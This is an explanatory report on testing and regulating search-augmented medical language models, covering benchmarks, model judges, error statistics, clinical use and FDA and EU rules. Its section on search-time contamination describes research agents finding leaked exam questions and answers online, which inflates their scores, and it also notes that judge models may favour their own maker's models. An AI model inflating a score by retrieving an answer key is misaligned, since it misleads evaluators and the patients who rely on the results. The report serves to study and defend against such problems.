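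Retrieval also helps models summarise research. In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) asked models to state the conclusions of 81 meta-analyses. The models did consistently better with retrieval than when they relied only on what they had learned in training. Extra medical training made little difference.

The evidence for rare diseases is promising but less direct. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, a meta-analysis of 15 studies, augmented systems ranked the right disease first 52.5% of the time, compared with 35.4% for models alone. But augmentation included agents and extra training as well as retrieval, and the two groups mostly contained different systems tested on different cases.

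Searching does little to help a strong model answer a settled question, such as which vitamin deficiency causes scurvy, and may make the answer slightly worse. The experts' study suggests that developers use a small set of test questions to decide whether to add retrieval, and that later systems might search only when the model's own knowledge seems insufficient. But models often give outdated facts with high confidence, so it would be safer to base the decision to search on the type of question. A system could always search when a question involves a dose, a drug interaction, a recent approval or a current guideline, even if the model's confidence seems high.

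## How to test a model that searches a changing web

Retrieval helps most with questions whose answers have changed since the model was trained, and these are also the hardest questions to use in a test. An ordinary exam keeps the same questions and answer key, so examiners can compare scores from year to year. A search-augmented model's score also depends on which pages exist on the day of the test, how the search engine ranks them and what software fetches them.

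### What can change between two tests

Companies update their models often, sometimes under the same name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* describes new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, released in August 2026 while the July versions remained in two other products, Codex and Work. The name "GPT-5.6 Luna" therefore doesn't identify the version tested unless the tester also gives the product and date. Results also vary by place and, as the Guardian found with AI Overviews, from one search to the next.

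The right answer can also change. *MedBrowseComp* (Chen, Moreira and colleagues, 2025) tests medical web search with questions such as which company most recently received approval for a cancer drug, counting approvals up to December 2024. The cut-off keeps the answer key valid, but a model can be marked correct for an answer that may be out of date, when a doctor would want the current one.

Scores can also differ because testers use different set-ups. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) reports that most developers of open models don't release the scripts they use to test them as search agents, so prompts and test environments vary widely. Its team ran every model with the same prompt and a limit of 128 tool calls. Without a common set-up, a gap between two published scores may come from the number of searches each tester allowed.

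### When the model finds the answer key

Many medical test questions are online with their answers, on exam-preparation sites, forums and sites that host datasets. A model that searches for help with a question may therefore find the question itself. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happened to Tongyi DeepResearch, an open search agent from Alibaba. They used a language model to check whether the retrieved text revealed the answer. The table shows the agent's accuracy and the share of questions for which the retrieved text revealed the answer.

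| Question set | Questions | Answer leaked (%) | Accuracy without search (%) | Accuracy with search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3 | 72.5 | 87.3 |
| MMLU, medical | 544 | 7.7 | 92.0 | 94.9 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0 | 73.2 | 76.2 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7 | 89.0 | 91.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, subset | 149 | 2.0 | 15.4 | 24.8 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9 | 28.5 | 40.6 |

On MedMCQA, the agent got about 95% of the leaked questions right and 85% of the others. Dropping the leaked questions would lower its score from 87% to 85%, still well above the 72.5% it scored without search. Leaks inflated the score, but most of the gain from searching seems to have had other causes. This assumes that the leaked questions were otherwise about as hard as the rest, and that the check found most of the leaks. In a comparison with human labels on Medbullets, the check found 83% of the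 leaks.

Wang and colleagues report inflation of up to 4% on the subset of Humanity's Last Exam. That looks too high, because the agent found the answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most two points. The 4% matches the gap between the agent's overall score and its score on questions where the search results included no suspicious web addresses. But those addresses often didn't help the agent. On MedQA and MedMCQA, it did worse on the questions where one appeared.

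Other products leaked more. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks could have raised its score only slightly, though they could raise it a lot on a harder test. Valyu, which seems to search curated sources such as PubMed, had no leaks on MedQA but a 78% leakage rate on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

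The PubMedQA result also shows that it isn't always clear what counts as cheating. When a doctor asks whether a treatment works, the product is meant to find the study that answers the question. Copying option C from an exam site is different, because patients' questions don't come with an answer key. A tester should decide before the test which pages are off limits, then check the text of the pages the model opened, since a list of banned websites will miss copies on forums.

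Writing new questions reduces the problem. BioASQ, a long-running biomedical competition, planned about 300 new expert-written questions for 2026 and released them in batches of about 80. MedBrowseComp published its test set in encoded form so that search engines would not index the plain text. Keeping questions private also helps, but only if their source is hard to find. *InclusionMed* (2026), an open project that compares medical benchmarks, has a private set of 312 diagnostic cases, but they are adapted from published reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, so a model that can search might find the original report and its diagnosis.

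### Live, frozen and controlled tests

In a live test, the product searches the real web, as it would for a patient. In a frozen test, every model searches the same saved collection. In a controlled test, the experimenter also knows the role of each document, such as which supports the right answer and which is false or outdated.

| Design | What stays fixed | What it can show | What it can't show |
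|---|---|---|---|
| Live | The questions | How well the product works for users on that day | Whether the model, the search engine or the web caused a change |
| Frozen | The questions and documents | Whether one model or retriever beats another | How the system copes with new pages and real rankings |
| Controlled | The questions, documents and their roles | How a false or outdated page changes the answer | How often users meet such pages |

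A frozen test lets testers change one part of a system at a time. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), for example, compared search methods on the same 40,181 passages, with each method returning ten. Testers need to save a whole collection with its own search engine, not just the results of a few searches. Otherwise a model that writes an unexpected query will get nothing back, even if the query is good.

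Scores from a frozen test depend on what the collection contains. Wang, Ma and Ni (2026), in *Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search*, point out that "not enough information" means different things in the two datasets they used. In SciFact, it means that a small collection has no evidence on the claim, although evidence may exist elsewhere. In HealthFC, it means that no evidence exists anywhere or that the evidence conflicts. A model that learned the SciFact meaning might tell a patient that nobody has studied a treatment when its collection was too small.

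Xiao and Yu's fictional worlds and HealthContradict's paired true and false pages are controlled tests. Larger collections can also contain documents whose roles are known. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) describes BrowseComp-Plus, a general search test of 830 questions with a fixed collection. People verified the documents that support each answer, and the collection also includes "hard negatives", which resemble useful documents but don't help. A medical version could add superseded guidelines and retracted trials.

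The designs work best together. If a product's score drops on the live web but the same model's score on a frozen collection doesn't, the web or the search engine has probably changed. If both scores drop, the model is the more likely cause. However, testers can't replace the search engine in many commercial products, so only the company can run the test on the frozen collection.

### What current medical benchmarks measure

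MedBrowseComp is a live test of 605 questions for search agents, built from 121 cancer trials. Each answer takes one to five linked steps. In one question, the agent starts with a trial's registration number and must find a drug in the more effective treatment, the company with the latest approval for that drug, and the company's share price on the day of approval. On a subset of 50 questions in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 with deep research got 25.5 right (one answer earned half a point) and Gemini 2.5 Pro with deep search got 24.5. With ordinary search, the two models got 19 and 14.

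Those models are long out of date, but their mistakes are still worth checking for. One agent used up its tool calls on early steps and had none left to look up the share price. Another relied on press releases instead of the Orange Book, the official US list of approved drugs and their patents. The test is less useful for patients because its answers are short facts about cancer drugs. A model could do well on it and still leave out a warning or agree with a false belief.

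The Text Retrieval Conference's biomedical track, BioGen, tests systems on a fixed collection of documents. *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*, by Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, describes a collection of 26.8 million PubMed abstracts that runs to about the end of 2024. In one task, systems answer questions from the public in at most 250 words, with up to three citations per sentence. Experts score the answer's accuracy and completeness and the share of unnecessary and potentially harmful sentences, and they judge whether each citation supports or contradicts its sentence.

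BioGen's other task measures whether a system can find counter-evidence. Each system gets a sentence from an answer and must find abstracts that support it and abstracts that contradict it. The score, F1, combines precision and recall. One team, InfoLab, scored up to 67 out of 100 for supporting abstracts but only up to 16 for contradicting ones. Several other teams scored below 5 for contradictions. Some sentences, such as one that defines cannabidiol, may have no abstracts that contradict them, which would lower the scores. But the gap is large, and *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) notes that contradictions became a main goal of the track only in 2025.

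HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, scores long answers but doesn't test search directly. It has 48,562 scoring criteria, written by 262 physicians (*ClinConsensus*, 2026). Each criterion carries positive or negative points (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025), so points can cancel out. An answer that earns 10 points for the right diagnosis and 8 for the right drug, then loses 8 for a dangerous dose, scores the same as one that gives only the diagnosis. *GAPS* (2025) objects that the point values have no formal link to the strength of the medical evidence.

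Current models score so similarly on HealthBench that *InclusionMed* dropped the benchmark after testing eight of them (the standard deviation was 4 points or less). It kept HealthBench Professional, a 525-case successor from April 2026. That benchmark covers consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research, according to Becker's Physician Leadership (*OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*). The table shows *InclusionMed*'s November 2026 results, on a scale from 0 to 100, for five of its ten highest-ranked models.

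| Model | Patient communication | Clinical decisions | Safety and ethics | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.0 | 63.6 | 62.5 | 56.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 78.5 | 62.9 | 59.9 | 51.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 64.4 | 52.8 | 51.0 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.4 | 51.2 | 21.0 | 42.6 |
| Median of all ten | 69.1 | 55.5 | 48.8 | 47.0 |

All ten models did better at communicating with patients than at making clinical decisions, so a clear, sympathetic answer is a poor guide to whether its medical advice is sound. The communication and calculation scores are the least certain, because each is based on fewer than 35 cases. *InclusionMed* sent the cases directly to the models instead of through their search products, so the scores are weak evidence of how well those products search.

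*MedProbeBench* (2026) comes closer to testing the whole process by having research agents write clinical guidelines and checking their citations claim by claim. But *InclusionMed* found enough material to reproduce only 104 of the 388 medical benchmarks it collected, and none of the five benchmarks in its current index is mainly about helping patients.

### A protocol for a hospital or developer

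A hospital comparing two search products for patients could collect 200 real questions about treatments and have clinicians list, for each one, the points a good answer needs and the mistakes that would be dangerous. Every reference answer should have a date and a source so that staff can update it when a guideline changes.

The hospital would then write each question in two opposite forms, such as one from a patient who expects a drug to help with back pain and one from a patient who doubts it. It should run each form at least three times, which makes at least 1,200 runs per product. The repeats show how often answers change by chance. Chance accounted for most of the disagreement that Yun, Kapoor and colleagues found between answers to oppositely worded questions.

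Repeats don't replace new questions, however. If a test has *m* questions with *k* runs each, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same question, the runs are worth about

*mk* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

independent questions. With 200 questions, five runs each and a correlation of 0.8, the 1,000 runs are worth about 238 questions. A tester with money for 1,000 runs would learn more about the overall error rate from 500 questions with two runs each, which are worth about 556.

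Testers should alternate between the products on the same days and from the same places, and record the date, location, model version and settings. They should also save every query, list of results and opened page, including the page's text, which may change later. Wang and colleagues note that commercial research agents usually return only a summary and a list of web addresses. A hospital buying a product can ask for the full logs as a condition of the contract.

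With those logs, the hospital can score queries, retrieved documents, opened pages and answers separately. Scoring only the final answer can miss problems in the evidence cited for it. When Wang, Ma and Ni trained a small model with rewards only for correct verdicts, its accuracy on SciFact rose from 80% to 89%, but the quality score of the evidence it cited fell from 66.8 to 64.0. Adding rewards for good evidence raised accuracy to 90% and the evidence score to 70.5.

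The clinicians should also weight each error by the harm it could cause. Suppose they give 1 point to a minor omission and 100 to advice that could cause serious injury. Product A makes 20 minor errors and scores 20. Product B makes five minor errors and two serious ones, and scores 205. A is safer, even though it makes far more errors. A weight of 10 for serious errors would also be reasonable, and would reduce B's score to 25, close to A's. The hospital should therefore publish the number of errors of each kind as well as the weighted total.

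Finally, the hospital should report results separately for each language and dialect its patients use, because a combined score can hide a serious gap. If 90% of the questions are in English and the rest are in Spanish, a product that gets 90% of the English questions and only half of the Spanish ones right would still score 86% overall. Native speakers should write or check the test questions in each language or dialect instead of leaving them to software. Existing benchmarks will be of limited help, since about 88% of those that *InclusionMed* collected include English, and 93% of the tasks in its own index are in English.

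### Language models as judges

Clinicians can't read thousands of long answers every time a product changes, so most of these benchmarks use a language model as a judge. The judge gets the answer and the criteria and decides which criteria the answer meets.

Model judges do well when the right answer is short. On MedBrowseComp's 50 questions, GPT-4.1 mini agreed with two human annotators 98% of the time. Longer answers leave more room for dispute. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors on HealthBench about as often as doctors agreed with each other. On average, that makes it a reasonable substitute for one doctor, but where doctors often disagree with each other, a judge can meet this standard and still often disagree with them.

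High agreement can also hide a useless judge if serious errors are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are dangerous, and a judge approves all 1,000. It agrees with the doctors 99% of the time and catches nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side approves an answer. Here both are 0.99, so κ is 0. Testers should also report the share of dangerous answers that the judge catches. To measure this, they need to show it plenty of dangerous answers, including some that sound confident and well written.

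A judge model may also favour answers from models like itself. In *InclusionMed*, OpenAI models judged the answers on both benchmarks in the reasoning score. GPT-5.4 judged HealthBench Professional, and GPT-6.1 Sol judged the diagnostic cases. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol came first and second in reasoning, so GPT-6.1 Sol was both a judge and one of the models tested. On PhysicianBench, which partly relies on software to check whether an agent carried out the right steps in a patient's record, Claude Fable 5.1 completed 62% of cases and GPT-6 Astra 46%. The tasks differ too much for these results to prove favouritism, but regrading the answers with a judge from another company would be a simple check. *ClinConsensus* already uses two judges, GPT-5.1 and a smaller model that physicians helped to train.

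Answer length is another source of error, since a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length. For questions about recent changes, the judge also needs the dated source. Otherwise it may rely on the same outdated information as the model and mark an outdated answer as correct.

A sensible compromise is to have clinicians read every answer that the judge flags as dangerous, plus a random sample of the ones it passes. The sample gives an estimate of how many dangerous answers the judge misses. If the company that runs the judge updates it, the hospital should regrade a set of old answers before comparing new scores with earlier ones.

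### What a test with no serious errors can show

Suppose a product answers 200 questions without a single serious error. Its true error rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is *p* and the questions are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* questions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that the result leaves plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

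(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

If a product makes no serious errors on 200 test questions, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on its serious error rate at about 3/200, or 1.5%. At that rate, it would make 15,000 serious errors if patients asked it a million questions.

| Questions with no serious error | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
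| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A reported rate of zero therefore means little without the number of questions. An OpenAI chart shows that GPT-5's thinking version failed to adjust to the user's local health context in 0.0% of cases, compared with 6.2% for o3. The true rate for GPT-5 could be as high as 3% if the chart used 100 answers, or 0.3% if it used 1,000. The same limit applies to subgroups. A hospital that finds no serious errors in the answers to 50 Spanish questions can't rule out a serious error rate of 6% among its Spanish-speaking patients.

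The rule also works only if the judge catches every serious error. If it catches only 80%, the limit for 200 questions rises from 1.5% to about 1.9%. Running the same 200 questions five times doesn't lower the limit to 3/1,000, or 0.3%, because a product that handles a question safely once will probably do so again.

Few hospitals can test a product on 30,000 questions, but they can concentrate on the dangerous ones. Suppose 5% of patients' questions concern overdoses, drug interactions or emergencies, and nearly all serious errors occur there. If the product makes no serious error on 600 such questions, its rate on them is probably below 0.5%, so they probably add less than 0.025% (0.05 × 0.5%) to the overall rate. Showing the same thing with randomly chosen questions would take 12,000. This approach depends on the hospital choosing the right categories, so it should also test a random sample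 of the other 95%, where the product could easily give false reassurance about a liver test.

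## What clinical use requires beyond a test score

A search-augmented model can do well in a hospital's tests and still harm patients, because most tests don't include the people who will use it. A patient may not mention a key symptom, and a doctor may accept a summary without opening the source. The right safeguards depend on who can notice a mistake.

| Use | Who can catch an error | What they need to see |
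|---|---|---|
| A patient asks alone | Usually only the patient | How urgent the problem could be, which details are missing, and what would change the advice |
| A clinician looks up evidence | The clinician | The passage behind each claim, its date or version, and any sources that disagree |
| A tool works inside patient records | The clinician who reviews its output, and sometimes a pharmacist or nurse | The evidence, plus the record entries the tool used, their dates, and what it couldn't find |

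### Patients asking alone

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had set the right answers in advance.

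The researchers randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. Command R+ searched the web before it answered. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. The table shows how often each model named at least one relevant condition, in percent.

| Model | Given the whole scenario | In conversation with a participant |
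|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 |

Participants in each chatbot group named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of their final answers. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one, so if a third of chatbot users did, about 47% of the control group would have. The groups did not clearly differ in choosing a course of action, and participants chose correctly 43% of the time overall.

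Information was lost both from user to model and from model to user. In a sample of 30 conversations, users began with an incomplete description in 16 and added symptoms later in only seven of those. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. The conditions in users' final answers were right 39% of the time, so users could barely tell the good suggestions from the bad ones. In one extreme case, two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

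Command R+'s web search did not solve these problems for its users. But the study can't isolate the effect of search, because the three models differed in other ways and many people in the control group also searched. The participants also had to imagine their symptoms, and the models date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions, but Bean and colleagues note that higher benchmark scores may not lead to better results with real users.

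Simulated patients are a poor substitute for real ones. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and its scores on the ten scenarios were unrelated to people's scores. A hospital that plans to offer patients a chatbot should therefore first watch real people use it, including people who read poorly or are new to chatbots.

A patient could also catch an error by checking the answer elsewhere. Only 12 of the 63 chatbot users in Yun and Bickmore's survey did so. The sample is small, so the true rate among similar users could plausibly be from 11% to 30%, and online survey workers may not be typical patients. Health professionals were the most common choice for checking information from the internet, but only 40 of 132 people chose them.

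These figures don't show how often people open the citations in an answer. Someone might cross-check by asking a relative, or open a link without comparing it with the answer. The companies could measure clicks on citations, but a click wouldn't show whether the user found the right passage.

### Clinicians looking up evidence

Doctors are better able than most patients to judge a source, but that doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) describes two randomised trials that gave doctors access to GPT-4. In one, access did not improve their diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources. In the other, it improved their reasoning about how to manage patients.

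Both trials tested a general model rather than a clinical search product, so they are only indirect evidence about tools such as OpenEvidence. Patil and colleagues warn that few large, independent studies follow clinical AI in use. Many published studies come from a single site, measure outcomes such as user satisfaction, or are funded by the company that sells the product.

Doctors can also trust a tool too much. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, says this "automation bias" can lead a doctor to follow wrong advice, or to fail to act because the software didn't prompt them to. Citations help mainly with the first kind of error, because when an answer omits a drug interaction, there is no citation for the doctor to check.

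A doctor who makes 15 searches a day and takes three minutes to check each answer would spend 45 minutes a day on checks. Showing the exact passage beside each claim would make checking faster, and a hospital could require a full check only for high-risk details such as doses. Patil and colleagues classify guideline retrieval as intermediate-risk. They recommend testing it locally, showing its sources clearly, and setting rules for handling uncertain or incomplete answers.

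### Tools inside patient records

A tool connected to patient records can be wrong about the patient as well as the evidence. Suppose it finds the current guideline and correctly calculates a dose, but uses a kidney test from eight months ago. Its sources would support every cited claim, and a clinician could find the error only by checking the date of the test. The FDA recommends that decision-support software tell clinicians about missing, corrupted or unexpected input data. The clinician may also know something that isn't in the record, for example that the patient has stopped taking a medicine.

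Mistakes in records can also persist. If a doctor signs a model-drafted note that contains a wrong diagnosis, the tool may later retrieve the note and treat the diagnosis as established. Labelling model-drafted text and linking it to the original test or examination would make such errors easier to trace.

The risk rises when a tool can act without approval. Patil and colleagues distinguish tools that draft text for a clinician from tools that place orders or send messages to patients. For tools that act, they recommend explicit permissions, points where a person must approve the next step, limits on which software the model can use, and a way to reverse important actions. For high-risk uses such as diagnosis and dosing, they also recommend silent testing, in which the tool runs on real cases but nobody treating the patient sees its output.

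### Harm that leaves no record

After reading about the harms of table salt, a 60-year-old man asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet. He replaced his salt with sodium bromide, which is toxic, and ended up in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors could not retrieve the conversation, so they never learned exactly what ChatGPT had told him.

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) use this case in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* to argue that much of the harm from AI health advice is invisible to the people who could prevent it. Only the user and the chatbot's operator can see a conversation, whereas a doctor's advice is noted in a chart, a harmful drug generates reports, and a misleading advertisement stays visible. Even the user may not realise that anything went wrong. Someone who was wrongly reassured, for example, may never connect the conversation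 with a late diagnosis.

Some record may exist outside the platform, because many chatbots let users reopen or copy old conversations. But a saved conversation usually shows only the answer and its links, not every query the model sent, the pages it rejected or the text of those pages that day. An investigator therefore still couldn't tell whether the error came from the search or from how the model combined the results.

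DeVerna and colleagues propose several remedies:

- a right for users to obtain their own health conversations
- a system for reporting and investigating harm, like the one for drugs
- access to deployed systems for independent researchers
- health answers drawn only from sources that medical bodies have vetted
- malpractice liability for chatbots that give medical guidance

They also want US law to remove Section 230 immunity for harmful AI health content. Section 230 protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, and whether it covers AI answers is unsettled. In May 2026 a Munich court treated AI Overviews as Google's own statements and ordered the company to stop repeating false claims about certain publishers. The ruling is preliminary and concerns damage to reputations, not health.

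Privacy is the most serious practical objection. A log detailed enough to explain an error may also reveal a pregnancy, an addiction or a psychiatric diagnosis. DeVerna and colleagues cite a survey in which 36% of people who used AI for health advice said a major reason was that they felt more comfortable looking things up privately. Some of them might stop asking if they thought a regulator could read their questions. DeVerna and colleagues accept that any rule must specify who gets access to what, and with what protections.

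As a compromise, the company could keep full logs for a few months and release one only when the user reports a problem. Investigators would then have the details they need for that case, while other conversations would stay private. Removing names is not enough, since a rare disease and a home town may identify someone.

The other objection is cost. DeVerna and colleagues point out that the major companies already have the technology to build such systems. But somebody would also have to investigate the reports. If one in 100,000 of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week filed a report, there would be 3,000 reports a week. Many of those people would have become ill anyway. The reports could reveal an unusual pattern, such as several bromide poisonings, but they couldn't be used to calculate an error rate. Starting with clinicians' reports of deaths, hospital admissions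 and near misses would be cheaper.

A law requiring access for researchers may not secure it in practice. The EU already requires very large online platforms to give researchers access to data, but DeVerna and colleagues report that compliance has fallen well short.

### Which products the rules cover

US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the agency's interpretation of the four conditions in the law. The software must:

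- not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing
- display or analyse medical information, such as a patient's symptoms, published studies or guidelines
- support or give recommendations to a health professional
- let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software

According to the transcript, the FDA interprets the second condition to cover studies, guidelines and other information that someone has independently verified as accurate and complete. A search tool for doctors that uses only dated guidelines and journal articles therefore has a good case for exclusion. Drawing on blogs and sales pages as well would weaken that case, even if the tool links to every source.

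The fourth condition also excludes urgent decisions, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the evidence. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for certain software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart problem, but it would regulate the same software if the prediction covered the next 24 hours. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, points out that the agency has not defined when a decision becomes time-critical.

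The condition concerns only what the software is meant to make possible, so a product could meet it even if doctors rarely opened a source. A hospital could test whether the review works by running a simulation with some deliberately wrong answers and counting how many the doctors catch.

The rules are different for patients. The FDA says that software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, although it chooses not to enforce the requirements for some lower-risk software. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency has not settled which functions of generative AI count as devices. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Patients are therefore using chatbots that have not gone through device review,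 even though they are less able than doctors to judge the answers.

In the EU, a manufacturer must monitor a medical device after it goes on sale. Whether software counts as a device depends largely on the purpose its maker states, so a general chatbot may fall outside these rules even if many people use it to interpret symptoms. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including automatic logging and human oversight. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The existing device rules still apply during the delay.

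### Approving a product that keeps changing

Device rules generally assume that a product stays the same until its manufacturer changes it. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that under US quality rules, a design change after release triggers new checks, but generative AI may change continuously or get worse without a design change. Search makes such changes more likely, because a new web page can change an answer while the product stays the same. The table lists a suggested check for each kind of change.

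| Change | Who makes it | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the model | The model's developer, often another company | Repeat the full test before switching |
| New prompt, ranking method or allowlist | The company that sells the product | Compare old and new versions on the same questions |
| Revised guideline or retracted paper | A medical society or journal | Update the reference answers and retest that subject |
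| New or altered web page | Anyone | Repeat a set of live searches every week |

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2026) is a discussion paper on problems of this kind, not guidance or a change in policy. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises the options for controlling changes, which range from the company documenting a change in its own files to the FDA having to approve it first.

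A predetermined change control plan falls between these extremes. The company describes in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and can then make those changes without a new application. For a guideline search tool, a plan might allow new editions from ten named medical societies, provided that the tool passes a test on each revised topic and the company can restore the previous edition. Such a plan would work well for a fixed collection with numbered versions, but it would be much harder to write for the open web, where nobody can list the coming changes. A regulator could still approve the limits on the search and the monitoring, but that approval would give little assurance about the answers patients will get next year.

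The FDA is also asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. This makes sense for a search product, since no test can include web pages that don't exist yet. But patients could be harmed before monitoring detects an error. This approach is easier to justify for a tool that helps doctors find guidelines than for one that tells patients what dose to take. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested similar trade-offs before but has been reluctant to adopt them.

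Companies, doctors and hospitals disagree about how to divide the responsibility. Health-care provider groups want developers to be accountable for safety and performance because developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The FDA has received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

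Developers are the right people to test the model and the search because they control both. But a developer may not know that a hospital uses a different antibiotic protocol or that its doctors read answers on a small screen between patients, so the hospital would still need its own tests. Its contract should also require the developer to give notice before changing the model or the search.

### Monitoring after release

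The FDA is considering three kinds of monitoring: repeating benchmark tests, having clinicians review samples of answers, and watching for declining performance. Clinicians who review only a small sample are likely to miss rare errors.

Suppose 0.5% of a product's answers contain a serious error, and a change to the search triples the rate to 1.5%. A hospital that reviews 200 answers a month would expect to find one serious error a month before the change and three after it. If it investigates whenever it finds three or more, it will have a false alarm in about 8% of normal months, or roughly one a year, and will miss the increase in about 42% of months after the change. If it reviews 1,000 answers a month and investigates at ten or more errors, it will have false alarms in about 3% of normal months and miss the increase in about 7% of months after the change, but its clinicians will have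 five times as many answers to read.

As in testing before release, a hospital could reduce the work by focusing on answers about doses, interactions and emergencies. Asking the same difficult questions every week would help the hospital detect changes in the product.

Outsiders have a harder time monitoring consumer chatbots. In *Testing the Black Box*, Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) tried to test whether chatbots give different health answers to different kinds of users. They couldn't reset the chatbots to a clean starting point or find out which details about a user affected the answers. Terms of service and bot-blocking software also restricted large tests. Companies changed the models without traceable version numbers, so another team could not reliably repeat the work.

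Gorijavolu and colleagues call for stable version numbers, public records of changes that affect health answers, and legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules. They also want companies to monitor health answers after release and publish regular safety reports. They point out that the FDA can already require similar surveillance for certain medical devices.

For a search-augmented model, a useful incident report would include the same search logs that a hospital should save during testing. It should also record what the patient or clinician did next, since a wrong answer that someone caught calls for a different response from one that led to an injury. If the cause is a page with false information, the company can block the page the same day. It can then search its logs for other answers that relied on the page and warn the people who received them.
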